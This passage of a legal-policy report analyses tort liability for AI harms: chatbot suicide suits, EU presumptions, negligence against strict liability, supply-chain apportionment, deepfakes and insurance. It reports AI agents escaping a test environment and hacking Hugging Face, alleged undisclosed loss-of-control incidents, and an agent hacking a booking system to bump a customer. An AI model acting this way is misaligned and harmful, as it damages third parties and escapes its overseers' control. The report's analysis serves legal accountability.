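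Social media companies have a stronger claim to Section 230, since their users write the posts, but courts have still let many suits proceed because the plaintiffs sued over the design of the platforms, including features that keep children scrolling. In November 2025 a California judge rejected the companies' Section 230 argument again and sent three cases to trial, as Atkins reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (2025). TikTok and Snap settled before the first trial began. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child.

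That plaintiff won even though the California court had rejected product liability for the platforms, so a claimant does not always need to show that software is a product. But one jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and $6 million is a small sum for Meta. The companies still have a reason to settle, because thousands of similar verdicts would cost far more.

The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The answer matters less for a developer's design choices, because the risk-utility test that most courts use for designs resembles negligence. It matters more for a deployer that sells a defective chatbot it did not build, because strict product liability can make a seller pay even if it was not careless.

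### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, but a family suing over a suicide also has to prove that the person would have lived if the chatbot had responded differently. American courts have often treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the causal link to someone else's earlier negligence. They make exceptions, for instance when the defendant was responsible for the person's care.

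Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users in distress would die by suicide each year if it responded safely, and 130 would die with a flawed version. The relative risk is 1.3, so the probability that the flaw caused any one death is 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23 percent. If the statistics were the only evidence, every family that sued would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 30 additional deaths.

The logs can help identify those 30. The neighbours of a polluting factory never had such evidence. A conversation in which the chatbot told a teenager not to confide in his parents supports a claim much better than one in which it kept giving him a helpline number. But people who would have died anyway may also have had disturbing conversations, so a jury that sees only the log of someone who died could easily overestimate the chatbot's contribution.

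Logs can also help prove a defect. An expert could give the logged messages to an earlier version or a competitor's chatbot and, if it responds more safely, offer it as a reasonable alternative design. Chatbots can answer the same message in different ways, so the expert would need to repeat the test many times.

The developer is in the best position to measure the harm. When it replaces one model with another for millions of users, it can compare how often conversations go wrong before and after. But that comparison could become the plaintiffs' best evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, although society relies heavily on developers to find them.

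### The states and the Hugging Face attack

States can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation by suing over deception. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, claiming negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices. Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. A state that proves a claim was misleading can usually seek penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

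In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

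If OpenAI has repeatedly lost control of its agents, that is strong evidence of fault, because it should have expected this to happen again. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company said it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

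Product liability would not easily cover this attack, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold them to anyone. Public nuisance fits better in one respect, because OpenAI was running the agents during the attack. Rhode Island's claim against the lead pigment makers failed partly because they no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. But a break-in at one company does not obviously interfere with a right common to the public. Bonta answers that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure and the public at large.

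The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents were a violation by both, the penalty would be $400,000. If the court instead counted misleading statements to a million Californians, it would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

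None of this would automatically compensate Hugging Face. To recover its own losses, it would probably have to show that OpenAI was negligent and that the damage was of a kind negligence law covers. The main federal law against hacking lets victims sue, but only over intentional access, and OpenAI would say that nobody at the company intended the break-in.

### Europe's new presumptions

The European Union's product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. A developer cannot escape liability just because its model changed through learning after the sale.

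Suppose a patient becomes seriously ill after a commercial health chatbot tells her to stop taking her medicine. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the chatbot was defective in any of these cases:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
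- the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the harm if such a defect typically causes injuries of this kind. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

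These rules address the claimant's lack of information, which Traynor raised in *Escola*. But the developer can rebut every presumption, so their effect depends largely on how readily national judges accept its evidence. Germany's presumption for polluting factories had little effect because operators could avoid it by showing that a plant had run normally.

The directive also leaves gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Companies can seldom use it, since only individuals can claim. Developers keep the 1985 directive's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered.

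In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, to help with some of these gaps. It would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims under national law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system therefore still depends on national law and the EU's rules on discrimination and data protection.

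### American statutes

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law removes one defence but does not make any element of the claim easier to prove.

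The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would go further. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. In autumn 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Congress had not passed either proposal by early December 2026. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

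### Strict liability or negligence

Ramakrishnan points out that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Some lawyers think existing law is good enough. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that consumer protection and product liability law can do much to rein in AI companies while Washington is deadlocked. The settlements by Character Technologies and Google give him some support, since the families sued under laws that weren't written for AI. But the companies settled before any court had found them liable, so the cases are weak evidence of what families could prove at trial.

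The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in 2027, that courts should hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable. Negligence cases usually concern a particular precaution that the defendant failed to take. Known precautions may not be enough to make an advanced AI model safe, and Weil doubts that courts would call the decision to build or release it negligent in itself. Under a negligence rule, a developer could then take every available precaution, release a dangerous model and owe nothing for the harm, as could a careful blasting firm that breaks its neighbours' windows.

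Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can apply to that decision. In his view, it covers conduct such as releasing a model openly, carelessly entrusting a dangerous one to others, using one in risky ways inside the developer's own business, and protecting one poorly against theft. He also worries that strict liability would discourage useful releases, because a developer would pay for the harm its model did but receive only part of the benefit.

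Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run without its knowledge. Publication would bring the public $500 million in benefits, of which the developer would earn $50 million, and no available safeguard could stop people from misusing the model. The table compares the two possible sizes of the harm:

| | Harm of $200 million | Harm of $600 million |
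|---|---|---|
| Net effect of release on society | gain of $300 million | loss of $100 million |
| Strict liability | no release | no release |
| Negligence, if courts judge the release itself | release | no release |
| Negligence, if courts judge only the safeguards | release | release |

Negligence gives the best result in both cases if courts judge the release itself and estimate the figures correctly. If courts look only at safeguards, negligence allows a release that does more harm than good. Strict liability prevents that release but also the useful one, because the developer would pay $200 million to earn $50 million. Strict liability is less likely to prevent useful releases when the developer sells the model through its own servers, because the developer can then charge customers for more of the benefit.

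Courts regularly find people negligent for lending a car to a drunk driver, so they can judge a decision to hand over something dangerous. But they have rarely held that a whole type of product should never have been sold. Courts are therefore more likely to find a developer negligent for giving a powerful model to a customer it has reason to distrust than for releasing the same model to everyone.

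Courts may also be unwilling to adopt Weil's rule. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The American Law Institute's current test for abnormally dangerous activities also excludes those in common use, and chatbots are widely used. Weil's supporters can answer that very few companies train the most advanced models. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders, companies must ask whether negligence is an adequate framework. Posner refused strict liability for the leaking tank car because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. The same reasoning would favour strict liability for AI agents if careful testing and monitoring could not keep them under control.

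### A malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a *behavioural malfunction doctrine* that would make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaved in a way that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a human, or that clearly violated what people could expect of a safe system, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still decide that the developer had taken reasonable care. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had. The rule resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, which let the jury in *Escola* infer negligence from the exploding bottle. Anat Lior, another law professor, argues similarly in the Axios article that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software.

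Ramakrishnan's second change would extend the duty of care to cover losses that negligence law often ignores. Currently, if an AI sales agent cheats a customer, or a chatbot has sexual conversations with a child and causes severe distress, a careless developer may owe nothing because nobody suffered physical harm. The need for this change is growing as agents act for their users. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. That customer's loss was too small to justify a lawsuit, even under the extended duty.

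The malfunction rule would help families in cases like *Raine*, and it suits the Hugging Face attack even better, because breaking into another company's servers would be a crime if a person did it. Under the rule, claimants would not have to prove what went wrong at the developer. They would still have to prove that the system's behaviour caused their loss, and the European presumptions offer more help with that.

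The rule does less for victims of misuse. If a model gives a competent answer to a chemistry question and the user makes a poison, the model may have worked as its developer intended. The victim would have to show that the developer should have refused such requests, monitored its users or not released the model in that form. Under Weil's rule, the victim would not have to show this, but the developer would also pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts cannot solve the problem alone, and wants regulators or independent experts to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

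## AI harms with many contributors or an unidentified source

The families suing OpenAI can name the company that built and ran the chatbot, and they often have records of the conversations. Other people harmed by AI know less. A health chatbot might combine one company's data, a second company's model and a third company's adjustments, and a fourth might offer it to patients. An injured patient knows which system caused the harm, but each company can blame the others. A woman who finds a fake sexual video of herself online may not know who made it or which AI model they used.

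### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which regulates automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. According to the official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the act sets out how to divide fault between developers and deployers when someone sues one of them under the state's existing discrimination laws, but it gives individuals no new right to sue.

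Colorado's act makes each company responsible in proportion to its fault. The law firm Lathrop GPM's note *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* adds that the act creates no joint and several liability beyond existing law. If the developer is bankrupt, a rejected job applicant may therefore be unable to collect the developer's share of the damages from the employer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to in a contract. A developer that advertises software for screening job applicants therefore can't avoid liability by forbidding that use in the manual.

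According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the act also voids any contract that makes one party cover liability for the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a large developer could require every small employer that licensed its software to pay for the developer's mistakes.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and no court has applied it yet. In October, while the state's lawyers were still revising the detailed rules, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply once the rules were final (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

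The European directive on defective products instead makes all the liable companies jointly and severally liable. This suits AI supply chains in one respect, because the companies choose one another. A developer that might have to pay for a customer's carelessness has a reason to check the customer and require it to carry insurance. But it might also refuse to deal with small firms, and a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't check its users.

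### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Any rule that divides damages by fault depends on how juries assign the percentages. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens when jurors want to blame the AI itself, which cannot be a defendant. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each person two of four cases:

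- a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice
- a weight-loss plan that a man got from a chatbot for a friend with kidney problems
- an author's manuscript that leaked after an editor put it into an AI system
- an AI system that deleted a business's files

Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some rules about damages and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed how much money each party would pay or receive.

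Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69, or 36 percent, blamed the AI in at least one. They did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. Participants blamed the AI in nearly 40 percent of their answers to the manuscript and deleted-files cases, compared with 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the diet. Those who thought their everyday AI systems had minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

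Participants blamed the AI in 97 answers. When they could no longer do so, they moved all of its share to the deployer in only about a quarter of those answers. In the other 71 (73 percent), they moved at least some of it to the user, the victim or both. This measure is based on the assumption that a deployer should answer for everything its system does, as an employer generally does for its employees. It therefore also counts participants who simply scaled up the other three shares in proportion. Compared with proportional scaling, extra blame fell on the user or the victim in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent).

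Three participants started with the same division in the manuscript case: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The table shows their second answers and what each would mean if the victim had lost $100,000 and the user had no money.

| Victim / deployer / user | Victim collects if each pays its own share | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
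|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. It doesn't help when blame shifts to the victim, because the victim's share reduces the award whether or not liability is joint and several. Nguyen and colleagues found that the AI's share of the blame shifted only to the victim in 23 of the 97 answers.

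The 27 percent figure is the better evidence that jurors would shift blame unfairly, since scaling up the remaining shares in proportion is also how American law usually divides the share of a party that can't pay. But it may be too high, because some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without learning that the AI was ruled out.

The last phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the result they want. Some rules have a threshold. One gives nothing to a victim who is at least 50 percent at fault, and another can require a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault to pay all the damages. Participants who learned such a rule moved their fault percentages across its threshold in 10 of 258 answers (3.9 percent), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) among those who learned only proportional rules. Nine of the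 ten moves helped the victim. One participant cut the victim's share of the fault from 50 to 49 percent and gave the same explanation as before.

None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 7.6). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would rarely invent fault to make a deployer pay. They propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Nevada and Oregon normally make each defendant pay only its own share, but they already make similar exceptions for hazardous substances.

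The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion about jurors. Participants decided alone, heard no lawyers and never learned that the user might be unable to pay, which is the fact most likely to sway a juror. Best and Donohue (2012) found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 percent of the fault in states where doing so would bar the claim, though the states may differ in other ways. The case for the exception depends more on who should bear the loss when the user can't pay than on how jurors behave.

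A judge could address both kinds of shifted blame by telling jurors to count the AI's conduct as the deployer's own. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court combined the two shares, and the 64 percent total put the employer past the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) would apply the same doctrine to AI and hold responsible whoever had the most control over the system, with joint and several liability for companies that shared control.

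### A Superfund rule for the supply chain

Hilbert considers a case in which one company supplies the training data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it (adjusts it with further training), a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm with it. He would divide responsibility according to how much each party's decisions shaped the harmful output. A company that stripped out a model's safeguards would bear more of the liability, and the original developer less.

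An injured person would struggle to prove those contributions, so Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund. He describes Superfund as making each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. The actual American rule is harsher, because a contributor can owe the whole clean-up cost unless it proves that the harm is divisible. Either version would put the burden of proof on the companies, which have the records.

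Harm from AI may be easier to divide among contributors than harm from mixed chemicals, because an expert can test each version of a system separately. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer to a logged question 2 times in 100, the fine-tuned model 8 times, and the finished product, with the deployer's instructions added, 20 times. Based on the increase at each stage, the original developer accounts for 10 percent of the danger, the fine-tuner for 30 percent and the deployer for 60 percent.

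Each company's share can depend on the order of the tests. If the deployer's instructions alone had raised the original model's rate from 2 to 16, the deployer would account for 70 percent and the fine-tuner for 20 percent. If the danger appeared only when both changes were present, there might be no reasonable way to divide the harm, and a court following the Superfund approach would hold both companies liable for all of it. The companies would also have to keep old versions of their systems for these tests, which they would have good reason to do if they bore the burden of proof.

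A legislature would still have to decide who counts as a contributor. Superfund lists four classes of liable party, and the Supreme Court held that Shell was not liable because selling a useful product is not the same as arranging to dump it. A company that sold a developer a general collection of text could make a similar argument, but the argument would be much weaker for someone who supplied thousands of sexual images of children.

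AI agents from different companies are harder to fit into this scheme. Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes systems in which one company's agent receives a request and passes parts of the work to other companies' agents. The software chooses the agents as it runs, so the deployer may not know which ones took part. If the harm comes from a miscommunication between two agents, testing each one alone might find nothing wrong.

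California's AB 316 stops companies from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't determine how they should share the loss. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handover, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Standards for recording agents' actions already exist, but she points out that no law requires companies to use them. She also suggests several ways to allocate liability, including a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

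### When nobody knows which model it was

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) explains why suing the people who make sexual deepfakes rarely works. Victims usually can't identify them, and those they do identify are often teenagers with no money. Section 230 protects the platforms that host the images. The paper therefore argues for holding AI companies liable for selling a defective product.

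Under their proposal, a tool would be defective if it let people make sexual images of identifiable people quickly, anonymously and without a trace. A company could avoid liability by blocking such images, or by recording who made them and embedding a *watermark*, a hidden mark that identifies the source. Synthesia, whose software generates videos, already keeps a record of every video its customers make.

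This would help a victim who knows which tool produced the image, perhaps because a classmate confessed to using it, but not one who has only the image and can't tell which company to sue. The companies with the worst records would therefore be the hardest to sue over them. If most companies adopted watermarks, fewer victims would be in this position, but a determined user can remove them.

Open-weight models pose a further problem because people who download them can remove the safeguards. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet its duty by publishing the model under a licence that forbids removing them. They accept that some users would ignore the licence, but hope the extra effort would deter casual abusers. A licence gives little protection against anonymous users, though, because the developer doesn't know whom to sue for breaking it.

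Victims of cyberattacks face a similar problem. If an attacker downloaded a model and ran it on his own computer, the model's developer has no record of what he did. The victim may not even be able to show that the attacker used AI, since people have long broken into computers without it.

### Market shares without interchangeable products

Lior argues that courts could use market-share liability when a victim can't tell whose AI caused the harm. She points out that a few large companies dominate the industry and use similar methods, and that some harms may take years to appear, as they did with DES. Her examples include AI-assisted gene editing and undetected errors in facial recognition. The rule would also give companies a reason to document and track their products. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply the rule beyond DES, and no court appears to have applied it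 to an AI system.

DES makers all used the same formula, but AI models differ in their training, abilities and safeguards, even when companies use similar methods. Unmodified copies of one open-weight model are interchangeable, but they all come from the same developer, so a victim who knew which model was involved wouldn't need market-share liability. Victims would need it only when they couldn't tell which of several different models caused the harm, and those models aren't interchangeable.

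The models also differ in risk. Hilbert cites audits that found open-source models less safe than closed ones. Suppose a company's image generator has 90 percent of the market and blocks almost all sexual images of real people, while an open-weight model with the other 10 percent blocks none. Market-share liability would make the company pay 90 percent of the damages, even though most of the images came from the open-weight model.

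The shares would also be hard to measure. A court could count paying customers, requests or images, and each would give a different answer. Downloads are a poor measure for open-weight models, because one person can copy a model for thousands of others or use a single copy to make a million images. The developer may have sold nothing. A court could instead estimate how often people misuse each model, but for models that run on private computers, the estimate would be largely guesswork.

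The fit is better on timing, since the date of a fake video rules out any model released later. But under the California rule, a victim must sue the makers of a substantial share of the product, and a 10 percent share was too small. Suing them would be difficult if the most likely sources were models from foreign companies or volunteers. Victims would still have to prove that each company had acted wrongfully, possibly outside product liability law. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability law almost certainly doesn't cover a developer that publishes a model without a commercial motive, though negligence law does.

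Usage logs would change the result more than any of these conditions. A company that runs its model on its own servers could search its logs and, if it found no matching request, prove that its model had not made the video. California's rule releases defendants who can prove this. If every company with logs cleared itself, the remaining defendants would be companies that kept no logs and developers of open-weight models. That group would be more likely to include the source, and companies would have a reason to keep logs. New York's rule doesn't let companies clear themselves, so it would give them no such reason.

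Searching companies' logs can't identify the source in every case. It would work well for a distinctive image but badly for a cyberattack, because the attacker might have asked for a hundred harmless-looking pieces of code through several accounts. Companies would also have to keep private conversations for years, and those records could be stolen.

### Why proof of cause rewards untraceable release

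A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record how people use it, and those records could help victims prove which model an attacker used. If the developer instead publishes the model for others to run, misuse becomes easier to commit and harder to trace. Ramakrishnan argues that requiring victims to prove causation can therefore encourage developers to choose the more dangerous form of release.

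The table uses invented figures to show the effect under strict liability and negligence, assuming that courts consider the hosted release careful and the open release careless.

| | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from misuse | $40 million | $100 million |
| Chance that victims can prove the source | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $20 million | $5 million |
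| Expected payment under negligence | nothing | $5 million |

Publishing the model causes two and a half times as much harm as hosting it, but under strict liability the developer pays a quarter as much in damages. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing if it hosts the model and $5 million if it publishes it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence here for this reason, but the advantage disappears if courts examine only a developer's safeguards and not its decision to publish. Even with that advantage, $5 million is a small penalty for an additional $60 million of harm.

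Developers also publish models for reasons unrelated to liability, such as attracting users and outside researchers. Hilbert notes that open models can be useful when a closed model refuses a request on safety grounds. It is therefore hard to say how often the effect on liability would change a developer's decision to publish a model.

Courts have often made causation easier to prove when a defendant was clearly careless, and Ramakrishnan expects them to do the same for AI. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a navy hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor was lost overboard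 and the captain did not search for him. The shipowner had to pay in full, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor.

These decisions would help the family of a teenager who died after using a known chatbot, or a company that could show which model its attacker had used. They don't help when the model is unknown, because in both decisions the court knew who had been careless and was uncertain only whether the carelessness had made a difference.

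A law that required companies to keep logs would make more harms traceable, but only those involving models that run on the companies' servers. An attacker who runs a copy on his own computer can switch off any recording built into it. Strict logging rules might also push people who plan to misuse AI towards open-weight models, so fewer harms would be traceable than the rules' supporters expect.

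Shifting the burden of proof would make it easier to hold the developers of those models liable, because they would have to show that another model, or no AI at all, was responsible. In the example above, if this raised the victims' chance of success from 5 to 60 percent, the expected payment under strict liability would rise from $5 million to $60 million, three times the figure for the hosted model. But developers of open-weight models usually have no logs to use in their defense, so a popular model's developer could have to pay for attacks that used its rivals' software. Many developers would probably stop publishing models, including useful ones.

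A narrower rule would shift the burden only when some evidence pointed to a particular model, such as a copy on a suspect's computer or a distinctive pattern in the attacker's code. If the developer had been careless in publishing the model, the court could make the developer pay in proportion to the probability that the model was the source, as Shavell's work on uncertain causes suggests. Victims without such evidence would still get nothing.

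## AI harms too large to pay for or too small to sue over

Identifying the model that caused a harm doesn't help the victim if the developer cannot pay or if the loss is smaller than a lawyer's bill. In the first section's formula, a firm expects to pay p × min(H, A). The largest AI harms exceed A, the developer's assets. For the smallest harms, p is close to zero because hardly anyone sues.

### Losses larger than the developer

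Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a powerful model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of a trillion dollars in property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, a developer that chose the less dangerous release might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care, and keep its assets.

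Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan objected to this kind of argument because a careless firm owes nothing for harm that care would not have prevented. The objection has little force here because the more profitable release adds four trillion dollars of damage, which is still more than the developer has.

The limit on what a developer can pay matters more when safety is expensive, as in Ramakrishnan's other example. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns add each programme's cost to the expected loss. One counts losses only up to the developer's assets, and the other counts the whole harm.

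| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for the developer under strict liability | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer buys the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would push the developer towards both of the stronger programmes, but the figures support only the advanced one. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million to avoid a total of $60 million. If they demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would be better off buying the basic one and risking a finding of negligence.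 If courts could tell which catastrophes the advanced programme would have prevented, the developer's expected loss with the basic one would halve, and it would again choose the basic programme.

Liability can also make a failing company more reckless. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets expects to lose an $8 billion lawsuit. A rushed release might earn it $10 billion, and if the release goes wrong, its owners are no worse off because the lawsuit would have bankrupted the company anyway. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan worries about it because AI developers are already racing one another.

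Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that private insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay that much themselves. Private insurance would therefore do more to help smaller developers pay for harm, but no developer could buy enough to cover a trillion-dollar loss.

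### What insurers cover now

Much of the existing insurance cover for AI harms is accidental, because ordinary business policies often neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this *silent coverage*. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that as of March 2026 over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies. For example, a firm whose agent leaks customer data might claim on its cyber policy, although the insurer never charged for that risk.

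Insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy. A few specialist firms sell AI cover, with limits of $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

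*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations where the insurer's position could be identified, about 53 percent offered cover, 20 percent excluded it and 27 percent did neither explicitly. These figures come mostly from public material such as product pages, so they probably overstate what insurers would pay.

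They found no insurance product that covers a fault in one widely used model causing losses at thousands of firms at once. Insurance depends on most policyholders not having losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a single bad update could lead a large share of an insurer's customers to file claims together.

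Insurers also lack the claims history they normally use to set prices. Trout (2025) found "virtually no relevant case law or loss data" for catastrophic AI risks. Even for ordinary losses, claims can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then customers may be using a different model. Trout and colleagues want insurers to price policies partly on tests of the AI system, much as nuclear insurers use engineers' inspections. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI is insurable.

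The prices insurers mention suggest how uncertain they are. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of its limit each year. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent for catastrophic AI cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and to offer little cover above $500 million. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with at most $1.5 million for a typical cyber policy.

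### Insurance on the nuclear pattern

Several proposals adapt the rules for nuclear power to AI. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have to insure against this liability. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay, but doubts that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

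Under the 2025 paper's proposal, only a few leading developers would have to buy the insurance, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more and no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for biological weapons. They could not use a *captive*, an insurer that a company owns and that covers only that company, because it would have little reason to challenge its parent. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover, Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its policyholders own, and to threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers do not.

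A $2 billion policy would pay 1 percent of a $200 billion catastrophe. Its main benefit would be that the insurer, with its own money at stake, would inspect the developer. It is uncertain whether the insurer would demand strict enough precautions. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, so a mutual insurer that covered every leading developer might save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout favours strict liability partly for this reason. Compulsory insurance weakens Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability, because the insurer would lose money when the developer could not pay, though only up to the policy's limit.

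Trout and colleagues describe a further step, in which the rest of the industry pays what the responsible developer cannot. Suppose a model does $100 billion of damage, its developer can pay $20 billion, and five competitors split the rest equally. Each owes $16 billion, about 100 times the most that the American nuclear scheme can charge for one reactor. A charge that large could ruin a careful competitor, but the threat would give every developer a strong reason to check on the others. Ball warns that antitrust law may stop them from sharing safety information directly, so they would need an intermediary such as a public regulator.

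The coverage of such a scheme would also be harder to define for AI than for nuclear power. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), insurers and claimants might dispute what counts as an "AI incident". Inspectors can locate a leaking reactor and measure the radiation, but after a cyberattack they may not be able to show that the attacker used AI.

### The state as insurer

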